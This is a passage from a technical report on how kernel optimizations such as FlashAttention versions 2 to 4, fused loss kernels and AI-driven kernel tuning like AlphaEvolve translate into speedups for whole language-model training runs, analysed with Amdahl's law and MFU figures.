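Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak speed for matrix products. When Dao ran version 2 on it unchanged, the kernel reached 335 trillion FLOPs per second, only 1.5 times its best speed on the A100. Its utilization dropped from 73% to about 34%. Dao predicted that using the H100's new instructions would speed up attention by another factor of 1.5 to 2.

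Those instructions let separate parts of the chip work at the same time. A dedicated unit copies data from main memory while the matrix units multiply and other units do other work. Version 2 made little use of this because it ran the steps of attention one after another.

Waiting had begun to waste a lot of time because the units differ so much in speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the H100 computes only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second, about one for every 256 FLOPs that its matrix units can do. In a head whose vectors have 128 numbers, attention needs 512 FLOPs of matrix products per exponential. The exponentials therefore take half as long as the matrix products, or a third of the total time if the two run one after the other.

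Shah and colleagues overlapped the operations in three ways:

- **Separate roles for warps.** Some warps only load data and others only compute, so loading continues during the computation.
- **Alternating groups.** Two groups of warps take turns. While one computes its softmax, the other uses the matrix units. In one example this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion FLOPs per second.
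- **Overlap within a group.** A group starts the matrix product for its next block before it has finished the softmax for the current one. This requires extra registers, the small stores that hold each thread's current numbers, and they are scarce.

They tested two of these changes by removing each one from the finished kernel. The full kernel ran at 661 trillion FLOPs per second in this test, compared with 582 without the overlap within groups and 570 without separate roles for warps. Each change made the kernel roughly 15% faster.

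Version 3 was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass and 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast in the backward pass, as Dao had predicted. Its best speed was 740 trillion FLOPs per second, or 75% of the GPU's peak, and later tuning raised that to 840 trillion, or 85%. Shah and colleagues measured only the kernel, not whole training runs.

They also wrote an 8-bit version of the forward pass. The matrix units are twice as fast at 8 bits, but the kernel reached only about 1,200 trillion FLOPs per second, 1.6 times the 16-bit speed in the same paper. One reason is that the exponential unit doesn't get any faster at lower precision. The 8-bit kernel also lacked some scheduling improvements. As under Amdahl's law, when lower precision speeds up only the matrix products, the overall speedup is smaller than theirs.

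### Version 4: exponentials and shared memory

Version 3 doesn't run on the B200, a GPU from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, because the B200 doesn't support Hopper's matrix instructions. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) had to rewrite the kernel in *FlashAttention-4*, and they found that the operations that limit attention's speed had also changed on the B200.

Each multiprocessor on the B200 does 8,192 FLOPs of matrix arithmetic per clock cycle, twice as many as on the H100. But it still computes 16 exponentials and reads 128 bytes from shared memory per cycle. Zadouri and colleagues explain that chip designers have limited power and silicon area, and devote them to the units that matter most. Ivanov and colleagues had found a similar imbalance on the V100.

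#### Counting the cycles

The kernel processes attention in tiles. A typical tile combines 128 queries with 128 keys, and each vector has 128 numbers. The forward pass needs two matrix products per tile, each with 2 × 128³ FLOPs, so the least time for the matrix products is

4 × 128³ / 4,096 = 2,048 cycles on Hopper

4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles on Blackwell

The tile needs one exponential for each of its 128² scores. At 16 exponentials per cycle, this takes 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles on both chips. Reading from shared memory takes 768 cycles on Blackwell, less than either the matrix multiplications or the exponentials.

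The total depends on how well the kernel overlaps the work, and the table below gives the two extremes. It also includes the B300, a later Blackwell GPU that computes 32 exponentials per cycle, and a hypothetical chip whose matrix units are twice as fast as the B200's. The B300 figures assume that its matrix units match the B200's.

| Cycles per tile | H100 | B200 | B200 with matrix units twice as fast | B300 |
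|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Total without overlap | 3,072 | 2,048 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Total with perfect overlap | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The B200's matrix units are twice as fast as the H100's. If the matrix products and the exponentials don't overlap, this reduces the total time by a factor of only 1.5, as Amdahl's law predicts for a part that takes two thirds of the time. If they overlap perfectly, the total is the time of the slower operation, and it falls by the full factor of 2. The two operations take equally long on the B200, so even with perfect overlap, infinitely fast matrix units would leave the total at 1,024 cycles.

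The tie also makes the kernel harder to write, because any pause in either unit on the B200 delays the computation, whereas the H100's exponential unit could be idle half the time without delaying anything.

#### Two software remedies and a hardware one

The first remedy moves some of the exponentials to other units. To compute 2^2.3, for example, the kernel splits it into 2² × 2^0.3. Multiplying by 2² only requires changing the exponent bits in the number's binary form. For 2^0.3, the kernel uses a polynomial with four terms, which runs on the ordinary arithmetic units and gives 1.2311, correct to four decimals. The polynomial is off by at most 0.009%. That's about 600 times less accurate than the exponential unit, but the next step rounds the result to 16 bits, which introduces errors of up to 0.39% anyway.

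Zadouri and colleagues compute only 10–25% of the exponentials this way, because the polynomial needs more registers and takes longer. At 25%, the exponential unit's work falls from 1,024 cycles to 768. The tile still needs at least 1,024 cycles because the matrix products take that long, but the exponential unit is no longer busy for all of them, so the kernel can get closer to that minimum.

The second remedy reduces the number of corrections in the running softmax. In the example with the scores 1, 3 and 4, the kernel corrected its earlier results as soon as a larger score appeared. It could instead keep subtracting 3. The last score then contributes 2^(4−3) = 2, and the sum is 3.25 instead of 1.625. The averaged values double too, so the final division cancels the difference. Version 4 corrects its earlier results only when the largest score has risen by more than 8, which would make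 the numbers more than 256 times too large. This saves ordinary multiplications rather than exponentials, and other work doesn't have to wait for them.

The B300 addresses the bottleneck in hardware, with a faster exponential unit that cuts the time for the exponentials to 512 cycles. Matrix units could then double in speed once more before the matrix multiplications and the exponentials again take equal time. The faster unit also makes the polynomial much less useful, an example of how a software workaround can lose its value when the next chip removes the bottleneck.

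#### The backward pass

The backward pass has a different bottleneck, which is shared memory traffic. On the B200, moving data in and out of shared memory takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the five matrix products and 1,024 for the exponentials. Even with perfect overlap, the matrix units can be busy at most 77% of the time.

On Blackwell, two groups of threads with separate shared memories can compute one matrix product together, so each group loads only half of one input. Zadouri and colleagues used this to cut the time spent on shared memory access to 2,688 cycles, which raises the limit on utilization to 95%. Shared memory access still takes slightly longer than the matrix products.

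These limits add up to 1,024 cycles for the forward pass and 2,688 for the backward pass, so the backward pass accounts for 72% of attention's minimum training time. The B300's faster exponential unit does not reduce the backward pass's minimum.

#### The lead over Nvidia's library

Version 4 reached up to 1,613 trillion FLOPs per second, or 71% of the B200's peak. Its forward pass was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel in Triton, a higher-level language for GPU programming, and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. The version 4 paper, like the version 3 paper, reports kernel benchmarks but no measurements of whole training runs.

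The lead over cuDNN didn't last. Zadouri and colleagues worked with the cuDNN team to add some of their techniques to the library, starting with versions 9.13 and 9.14. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 9.13.1 describe forward attention on Blackwell as "significantly improved". According to the paper's accompanying blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, the latest cuDNN performs similarly. The developers of the competing kernel had little reason to understate their own lead, although one of the paper's six authors works for Nvidia.

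The factor of 1.3 is therefore the gap between two implementations at one moment. Laboratories that use cuDNN have since received much the same improvement through a library update, so counting both improvements would count the same gain twice. Others, including AI agents that evolved a kernel called AVO, have continued to work on attention for this generation of chips.

### The sawtooth of utilization

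The four versions compare as follows:

| Version | GPU | What limited attention before | Main changes | Best utilization | Kernel speedup | Whole-run speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | Memory traffic for the table of scores | Blocks, running softmax, recomputation | 25–40% | Up to 7.6× over standard attention | 1.15× (BERT), 1.7× (GPT-2, over Megatron-LM) |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | Idle multiprocessors, exchanges between warps | Work divided by queries | 73% | About 2× over version 1 | 1.04× to 1.29× over version 1 |
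| 3 (2024) | H100 | Units waiting for each other | Overlap of loading, matrix products and softmax | 75%, later 85% | 1.5× to 2× over version 2 | None published |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | Exponentials and shared memory | Polynomial exponentials, fewer corrections, shared loading | 71% | 1.1× to 1.3× over cuDNN 9.13 | None published |

On the A100, utilization rose from at most 40% to 73%. Version 2 reached only about 35% on the H100, and version 3 raised that to 75%. For the B200, Nvidia reports that version 4 is 3.6 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass with texts of 32,768 tokens. If version 4 ran near its best speed in that test, version 2's utilization was about 20%. Over time, utilization fell sharply with each new chip and then recovered.

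The drops have become deeper because old kernels are written for a different balance between the units than newer chips have. The recoveries all end at similar levels, between 70% and 85%. We would expect this pattern from a component whose floor falls with each new chip. On any one chip, the gains saturated within one or two rewrites.

### How much is software and how much is hardware

FlashAttention's best speed rose from 230 trillion FLOPs per second with version 2 on the A100 to 1,613 trillion with version 4 on the B200, a factor of 7.0. The chips' peak speed rose from 312 to 2,250 trillion, a factor of 7.2. By this measure, hardware accounts for the whole increase, and two rewrites of the software only kept utilization roughly constant.

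This gain required both new hardware and new software. A laboratory that replaced its A100s with B200s but kept version 2 would have gone from 230 to roughly 450 trillion FLOPs per second, a factor of 2. The new software provided the other factor of 3.6, but it could not have done so on the A100. Version 2 already ran at 73% of that chip's peak, so no kernel that does the same arithmetic could have been more than 1.4 times as fast.

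The two contributions depend on each other, so there is no one correct way to divide the total between them. The fixed-chip comparison matters most for whether software gains compound. On the A100, version 2 was 3 to 10 times as fast as standard attention, and little was left to gain after that. The product of the speedups from all four papers is much larger, but it does not describe any one machine, because much of the later gain came from recovering losses that new hardware had introduced.

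Some of the improvements do last, though each can raise efficiency only once. Every later version still works in blocks with a running softmax, because writing the table of scores to main memory would be wasteful on any of these chips. Version 4 also assigns the longest pieces of work first, so that no multiprocessor is left with a long one at the end. Zadouri and colleagues say this works on all GPU architectures. On an H200, a Hopper chip, it made attention with a causal mask (which lets tokens draw only on earlier ones) 4–14% faster.

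The recovery also takes time. Nvidia described the H100 in 2022, and version 3 followed in July 2024. Nvidia described Blackwell in 2024, and the first code for version 4 came out about eight months before the 2026 blog post. Until the new kernel exists, a laboratory using the old one pays for a chip that runs attention at a fifth or a third of its peak speed. Faster kernel development, by people or AI systems, could shorten these delays even if it never raises the final utilization. Version 4 may help because it is written in a Python-based language that compiles a forward kernel in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for version 3.

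### Attention's share of the arithmetic

The training speedup from a faster attention kernel depends on the length of the texts. Let s be the context length, the number of tokens in each text, and d the width of the model, the number of numerical values that represent each token.

A standard layer has about 12d² weights. Each costs two FLOPs per token in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, so the products with weight matrices take 24d² FLOPs per token. In attention, each token's query meets s keys, and the proportions then average s values. Each of the two steps takes 2sd FLOPs, or 4sd together. Attention's share of the layer's arithmetic is therefore

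4sd / (24d² + 4sd) = s / (6d + s)

Training triples both terms, so the share stays the same. It depends only on the ratio of context length to width and reaches one half when the context is six times the width. In a model with d = 4,096, that happens at 24,576 tokens.

This assumes that every token draws on every other token. Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which halves attention's arithmetic and changes the share to s / (12d + s). For a model with d = 4,096, the shares are:

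| Context length | Share without causal mask | Share with causal mask | Speedup of the layer if masked attention becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8% | 4% | 1.02× |
| 8,192 | 25% | 14% | 1.08× |
| 32,768 | 57% | 40% | 1.25× |
| 131,072 | 84% | 73% | 1.57× |

The last column is calculated with Amdahl's law, using the share of arithmetic as the share of time. The same kernel improvement would be hard to notice at 2,048 tokens but makes the layer more than 1.5 times as fast at 131,072.

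Published utilization figures often count attention's arithmetic in full, although the causal mask makes about half of it unnecessary. Dao follows this convention in reporting an MFU of 72% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model at 8,192 tokens, but notes that one could argue for halving the attention count. If the model has the same shape as the GPT-3 model of that size, with 32 layers and a width of 2,560, halving the count would reduce the MFU to about 60%.

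### Share of arithmetic and share of time

Attention's share of the time is usually larger than its share of the arithmetic, because it runs at a lower utilization than ordinary matrix products. Suppose attention makes up 25% of a layer's arithmetic and runs at 35% of peak, as version 2 did on the H100, while the other matrix products run at 80%. If the whole layer would take 1 unit of time at peak speed, attention takes 0.25/0.35 = 0.71 units and the rest takes 0.75/0.80 = 0.94, so attention accounts for 43% of the time. Raising its utilization to 75%, as version 3 did, makes the layer 1.30 times as fast and reduces attention's share of the time to 26%, close to its share of the arithmetic. Including memory-bound operations and communication, which this calculation ignores, would make these effects smaller.

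Measured training runs show the same difference. BERT-large has a width of 1,024, and at 512 tokens attention makes up 8% of its arithmetic. If attention had also taken 8% of the time, eliminating that time entirely would have made training only 1.08 times as fast. Dao and colleagues measured a 1.15-fold speedup, so attention must have taken at least 13% of the time in the older implementation, assuming the rest of both programs ran equally fast.

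Version 2's tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model suggest the same. At 8,192 tokens and an assumed width of 2,048, masked attention makes up 25% of the model's arithmetic. Training became 1.29 times as fast when attention became about twice as fast, which implies that attention had taken about 45% of the training time. This estimate is rough, since the share would be 55% if attention became 1.7 times as fast and 34% if it became 3 times as fast.

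As a kernel improves, the two shares converge. A laboratory that relies on an old profile will therefore overestimate the value of further work on attention, unless it has since moved to longer contexts.

### Longer contexts

Contexts often do grow, partly because faster attention makes longer ones practical. In version 1's tests, training GPT-2 small took 2.7 days with a context of 1,024 tokens and 3.6 days with 4,096. The 4,096-token run was still faster than Megatron-LM's 4.7 days at 1,024 tokens, and it produced a better model. Dao makes a similar point about version 2. Attention's time per token is proportional to the context length, so a kernel twice as fast lets a laboratory double the context without increasing that time.

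This is Gustafson's argument applied to attention, and the longer contexts make the next kernel improvement worth more. Widening the model has the opposite effect. If a laboratory makes its model four times as wide and keeps the context at 8,192 tokens, attention's share falls from 25% to 8%.

Longer contexts increase the value of a kernel improvement, but they don't change how much faster a kernel can get on a given chip. A kernel at 75% of peak can become at most 1.33 times as fast, whether attention takes 4% of the time or 73%. Longer contexts also add arithmetic. With a causal mask and d = 4,096, a layer needs 3.5 times as much per token at 131,072 tokens as at 2,048. At the longer length, a method that skips part of attention's arithmetic can save more than any kernel that does all of it. Dao and colleagues presented such a method in 2022, a variant of FlashAttention that computes only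 selected blocks of the table. It ran 2 to 4 times as fast as version 1, but its result is approximate, unlike FlashAttention's, so its value also depends on how well the model still learns.

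## How much faster kernels speed up whole training runs

The third and fourth FlashAttention papers timed only the kernel. Google has published both how much faster one of its own kernels became and how much time this saved in training Gemini, its main family of language models. An AI system found the improvement.

### A matrix product in Gemini's training

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. They used it on a matrix multiplication kernel that helps to train Gemini on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses the tile sizes, without changing the arithmetic.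 It developed the new rule on half of the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

Amdahl's law, run backwards, gives the kernel's share of the training time. Speeding up a share p by a factor of s saves p × (1 − 1/s) of the total, so

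p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) = 5.3%

Even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only 5.3%. A second 23% improvement would save 0.8% of the original training time, and a third would save 0.7%.

The white paper's wording, "average 23% kernel speedup", is consistent with this calculation. If Google had meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, the kernel's share of training time would be 4.3%. Rounding matters more, because a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the share between 2.7% and 8%. The 23% is also an average over kernel shapes, and training may use some shapes much more than others.

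The saving in engineering time was larger. Novikov and colleagues say that tuning the kernel used to take several months and now takes days, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks. Faster tuning would help most when a new chip arrives.

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's chip design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres but doesn't make any training step faster.

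A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. It described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, and reported that the system found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models with AlphaEvolve, and the software company Schrödinger made the training and use of its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. Both results come from customer stories without published baselines. Klarna's model also improved in quality, so the change probably did more than speed up the same arithmetic.

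### Fusing the output layer with the loss

Kernel fusion has produced larger gains for whole runs, partly because it saves memory, a benefit that Amdahl's law does not cover. The end of the forward pass is a good example. The output layer multiplies each token's final vector by a large matrix to score every vocabulary entry as the possible next token. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token.

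The table of scores has a row for each token and a column for each vocabulary entry. *Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Google's Gemma model, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 entries. Eight texts of 4,096 tokens each produce 8.4 billion scores, which take 16.8 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. The backward pass needs a gradient for every score, so a simple implementation uses another 16.8 gigabytes.

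Liger Kernel, a library of fused kernels from LinkedIn, processes the tokens in chunks. For each chunk, it computes the scores and loss, then overwrites the scores with their gradients. It uses these gradients to compute those for the output matrix and the layer below before starting the next chunk, so memory never has to hold more than one chunk's scores.

Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024), in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*, went further with Cut Cross-Entropy, a kernel developed at Apple that never writes the table to main memory. It uses the fact that the loss for one token is

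log(sum of the exponentials of all scores) − (score of the correct token)

The second term needs only one score. For the first term, the kernel computes blocks of scores on the chip and adds them to a running sum, much as FlashAttention does. The backward pass recomputes the scores. To save time, it skips every block in which all probabilities are below 2^(−12), or about 0.02%, because 16-bit rounding would lose their contribution anyway. In the models that Wijmans and colleagues examined, fewer than one probability in 5,000 reached this threshold.

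They compared several ways of computing the loss and its gradients on an A100, using 8,192 tokens and the dimensions of a small Gemma model:

| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 208 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | 16,000 MB | 143 ms |
| Torch Tune, 8 chunks | 9,631 MB | 169 ms |
| Liger Kernel | 1,474 MB | 304 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | 1,164 MB | 145 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy without skipping | 1,162 MB | 357 ms |

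The layer's three matrix products (one forward, two backward) need 29 trillion FLOPs, which take at least 93 milliseconds on this chip. A kernel that did all of this arithmetic could therefore be at most 1.5 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. Memory use could fall by a factor of almost 14 before reaching the 1,161 megabytes that the gradients themselves occupy. Cut Cross-Entropy came within 3 megabytes of that minimum, so no later kernel can achieve a similar reduction.

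Liger's loss kernel saves almost as much memory but takes twice as long as compiled PyTorch. Wijmans and colleagues explain that using more chunks saves memory but takes longer. Liger's formula for chunk size gives 64 chunks of 128 tokens in this test, and the kernel goes through the 1.2-gigabyte output matrix again for each chunk.

Hsu and colleagues also measured whole fine-tuning runs, in which a finished model receives further training. They used four A100s and texts of 512 tokens, and compared the complete Liger library, which fuses several other operations too, with the standard Hugging Face software:

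| Model | Training speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +42.8% | −54.8% |
| Mistral 7B | +27% | −21% |
| Qwen2 | +25.5% | −56.8% |
| Phi-3 | +17% | −13% |
| Gemma 7B | +11.9% | −51.8% |

The paper's summary gives average gains of 20% more speed and 60% less memory. The five models in the table average 25% more speed and 39% less memory, so the 60% figure looks high for a typical case. Individual kernels sped up much more than the whole run. The normalization kernel was about 7 times as fast in the largest test, and the kernel that encodes token positions was about 8 times as fast.

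These results also look better because the Hugging Face baseline is slow. In the GPT-2 test from the first FlashAttention paper, Nvidia's Megatron-LM trained about 1.8 times as fast as the Hugging Face version. A laboratory whose software already fuses most of these operations would gain less from Liger.

### Why saved memory can matter more than saved time

Cut Cross-Entropy needed a slower variant for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from scratch. Skipping small gradients left rare tokens with no gradient at all, and summing gradients in 16-bit precision lost accuracy, both of which made the model worse. The corrected variant takes 313 milliseconds in the test above, more than twice as long as compiled PyTorch.

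Although the kernel was slower, it sped up the training of Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. The memory it saved let Wijmans and colleagues double the batch size, which cut training time by two hours (16%), a speedup of 1.19 times.

Larger batches help partly because they spread the optimizer update over more tokens. In the profile by Agarwal and colleagues, the update took 18.2% of the step, so doubling the batch would make training 1.10 times as fast even if no kernel got faster. Larger batches also tend to raise the utilization of matrix products, and they reduce the number of gradient exchanges per token.

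Engineers can spend the saved memory in other ways:

- **Less recomputation.** When memory is short, many training programs discard intermediate results in the forward pass and compute them again in the backward pass. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, so the arithmetic rises from three units to four. Enough free memory to avoid this could make training up to 1.33 times as fast.
- **Longer texts.** For the small Gemma model, the scores of a single text of 80,000 tokens would fill an 80-gigabyte H100. Without the table of scores, that memory becomes available for longer contexts.
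- **Better-balanced pipelines.** The output layer uses an unusual amount of memory for its arithmetic, which makes it hard to divide a model into equal pipeline blocks. Wijmans and colleagues expect their kernel to help with this, but they didn't test it.

The benefit depends on the model. Wijmans and colleagues calculated that their method allows batches 10 times as large for the small Gemma model on 16 GPUs, but only 1.5 times as large for Llama 2 13B, which has a smaller vocabulary and more layers that use memory. The benefit also shrinks beyond a certain batch size, because each extra text in a step then improves the model less. In a very large run, the total batch across all chips may already be near that size.

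### Utilization in large training runs

If kernel improvements kept adding up faster than new hardware undid them, the MFU of large training runs should have risen. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a Google language model, introduced the measure and also calculated it for earlier models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) reports it for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports it for a test at ByteDance. *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) give figures for newer models.

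| Training run | Chips | MFU | Useful FLOPs per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 21% | 27 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 2,240 A100 | 30% | 94 trillion |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 127 trillion |
| MegaScale test (2024) | 12,288 A100-generation GPUs | 55% | 172 trillion |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 380–430 trillion |
| *EngGPT2* | A100 | 21% | 66 trillion |
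| *Beam Model Technical Report* | B300 | 21% | 473 trillion |

MFU rose quickly until about 2022 and has shown no clear upward trend since. Each chip in the Beam run did about 18 times as much useful arithmetic per second as each chip in the GPT-3 run, but peak chip speed also rose 18-fold, from 125 to 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second, so MFU was practically the same. As with attention kernels, software improvements roughly kept pace with the hardware but didn't add to the speedup from faster chips.

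This is a small and uneven sample. The models differ greatly in size and design, and leading laboratories rarely publish MFU figures for their newest models. The figures also depend on what people count:

- **Recomputation.** *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter video and image model on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Its reported MFU rose from 26% to 33% when the calculation included recomputed arithmetic, with no change in training speed.
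- **Attention.** The Beam figure leaves out attention's arithmetic, which was about 2% of the total there. The formula in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts it in full, and it makes up 22% of the total for an 8-billion-parameter model with texts of 8,192 tokens.
- **Precision.** The same paper trains in 4-bit precision but divides by the chip's 16-bit peak. Calculated this way, MFU can exceed 100%, so it can't be compared with the utilization of a 16-bit run.

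#### What pulls utilization down

New chips lower MFU at first, just as they lowered the utilization of older attention kernels. Their peak speed also rises faster than their network speed.

Larger clusters have a similar effect. Llama 3 reached 43% MFU on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. Meta kept the total number of tokens per step constant, so each group of GPUs had fewer texts to process while the overhead stayed much the same. With texts of 131,072 tokens instead of 8,192, MFU fell to 38%.

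Very small models run inefficiently too. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports on five Romanian language models trained on four H100s. Launching kernels, moving data and synchronizing the GPUs took up a large part of each training step for the smallest models. Utilization was highest for the mid-sized models and fell again for the largest, which has 6 billion parameters.

The Beam model is sparse, so each token uses only some of the model's weights. MFU counts only the arithmetic for those weights, but the chips still store and update all the weights. Suppose a layer has 16 groups of weights, called experts, and each token uses one. Each expert processes on average a sixteenth of the tokens, so the chip does a sixteenth as much arithmetic for every weight it loads, and a compute-bound matrix multiplication can become memory-bound. Tokens may also have to move between chips to reach their expert.

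A model with a lower MFU can still train faster. If a sparse model needs a third of a dense model's arithmetic for the same quality but runs at an MFU of 20% instead of 40%, it trains 1.5 times as fast. Sparsity is an algorithmic gain here, even though MFU falls. Similarly, part of the Beam's low MFU of 21% comes from the model's design, so the ceiling of 1/MFU doesn't mean that engineers could make it run almost five times as fast.

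MFU can also change within one project. *EngGPT2* averaged 21% in pretraining, with a peak of 31%, but only 14% in training on long texts and 8% in a later phase. In that later phase, data-dependent rules determined which tokens could attend to each other, and the chips handled these irregular patterns poorly. The developers accepted the lower MFU to improve how the model learned.

### Software gains on unchanged hardware

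A cleaner test keeps the chip and the task the same. MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Companies submit results about twice a year, so comparing two results on the same chips shows how much their software has improved.

Between June 2023 and June 2024, Nvidia made 512 H100s 27% faster at the benchmark's GPT-3 task. In November 2024, it reported that each H100 was 1.3 times as fast as when the task was introduced. Most of the gain therefore came in the first year. This is consistent with gains leveling off on a given chip, though the 1.3 figure is rounded and may refer to systems of a different size.

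The 27% improvement is much larger than the 1% from AlphaEvolve's kernel because it combines changes to many parts of the software. Such gains can't continue for long on the same chip, because the remaining speedup is at most a factor of 1/MFU.

MLPerf results show what a vendor's best engineers can do on a public task they have prepared for, so other training runs may improve more slowly or start from a lower level. The benchmark also lets entrants adjust some training settings within limits, so shorter times can include small algorithmic gains.

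ByteDance's MegaScale software trained a 175-billion-parameter model 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM on the same 12,288 GPUs. Jiang and colleagues overlapped communication with computation, improved several kernels and sped up data loading. They also changed the model's layers and optimizer, so the speedup didn't come only from systems improvements.

### Communication, idle time and slow chips

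As kernels get faster, chips spend a larger share of training time waiting. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that communication takes about 10–15% of the time when 64 GPUs share a model's weights, and that idle time in a pipeline of four blocks adds about 15–25%. These figures are rules of thumb, but they are good enough for an example.

Suppose a training step takes 100 units of time, of which the chips spend 68 computing, 20 idle in the pipeline and 12 waiting for communication. If every kernel becomes twice as fast, computing takes 34 units and pipeline idle time falls to 10, but communication still takes 12. The step now takes 56 units, a speedup of 1.79 times, and communication's share of it has grown from 12% to 21%.

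The actual speedup could be much smaller, because training software runs some communication at the same time as computation. Suppose that another 50 units of communication ran during the 68 units of computing, adding no time to the step. After the kernels improve, computing takes only 34 units, so the other 16 units of communication become waiting time. The step then takes 72 units, a speedup of 1.39. A profile of the original step would have shown only 12 units of waiting, so engineers would have expected a larger speedup.

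*GraniKV* (Jeon and Yoo, 2026) describes this limit in serving, where finished models answer users. Splitting a model over more GPUs increased the share of the time for each new token that went to communication, which limited how much time a faster attention kernel could save.

Slow chips, called stragglers, become a bigger problem in larger clusters. In ordinary synchronized training, all chips have to finish a step before the next one starts, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip needs. If each GPU has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay in each step, delays affect 0.6% of steps with 64 GPUs and 81% with 16,384. Faster kernels don't fix delays caused by faulty parts or congested networks, and they make a delay of fixed length a larger share of the step. According to the same textbook, placing a job on randomly chosen machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower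 because of network congestion.

Failures add to the time GPUs spend waiting. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Most of them came from hardware. Automatic recovery kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. Without it, downtime would have cancelled much of the benefit from faster kernels.

Training also runs slowly for a while after each restart. Because of this, the Beam run averaged an MFU of 18% over all completed steps, compared with 21% when it ran steadily. At the steady rate, the same steps would have taken about a seventh less time. Gemini's training would have saved a smaller fraction of its time even if the kernel AlphaEvolve improved had taken no time at all.

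### Choosing which kernel to improve

Recent AI tools for kernel optimization account for the fact that most kernels take up only a small share of running time. AutoKernel (Jaber and Jaber) first profiles a model and estimates how much the whole model would speed up if a kernel ran 1.5, 2, 3 or 5 times as fast. Its agent then works on the most valuable kernel until five attempts in a row fail, the kernel reaches 90% of the chip's peak, two hours pass, or the kernel is twice as fast as at the start.

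In one of Jaber and Jaber's examples, matrix products take 62% of a model's time, so making them 1.3 times as fast would speed up the model by a factor of 1.17. But the example doesn't account for how close existing kernels already are to the hardware's peak speed. In their tests on an H100, Nvidia's library multiplied matrices with 4,096 rows at 76% of peak speed. A version 1.3 times as fast would have to run at 99% of peak, which no real kernel achieves. Their own kernel starts out much slower than the library's, so an agent could improve it a great deal without speeding up a model that already uses the library. They report no speedups for whole models.

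AMD's tool uses an estimate of headroom as well. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) ranks kernels by this score:

priority = share of GPU time × achievable speedup

This score can rank kernels in the wrong order. A kernel that takes 60% of the time and can become 1.05 times as fast scores 0.63, while one that takes 20% and can become 2.5 times as fast scores 0.50. But improving the first saves only 2.9% of the total time, while improving the second saves 12%. A ranking should instead use the time saved, which is p × (1 − 1/s). GEAK measures the whole workload after each change, so a bad ranking wastes search time but doesn't produce false gains.

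AMD reports that GEAK made whole workloads 25% to 108% faster, but these were all serving workloads, not training runs. Several of the gains came from replacing a poorly suited kernel with a version from another programming framework. A gain of 108% is possible only if the improved kernels took at least 52% of the time, roughly ten times the share of AlphaEvolve's kernel in Gemini's training. Much of the difference between 108% and AlphaEvolve's 1% therefore comes from which kernels were chosen and how good they were to begin with.

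A ranking by runtime also misses kernels that don't exist yet. Such a kernel might save almost no time in a profile, but without it a model couldn't run entirely on a faster chip. According to *KernelEvolve* (2026), by a team at Meta, the company's models for choosing advertisements use more than 200 operations to prepare their data. If a new chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to move that work to separate servers or wait to use the chip. An expert takes two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip. The team says its AI system has reduced this to hours and produced kernels for these models that are up to 17 times as fast as standard PyTorch.

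## Successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun

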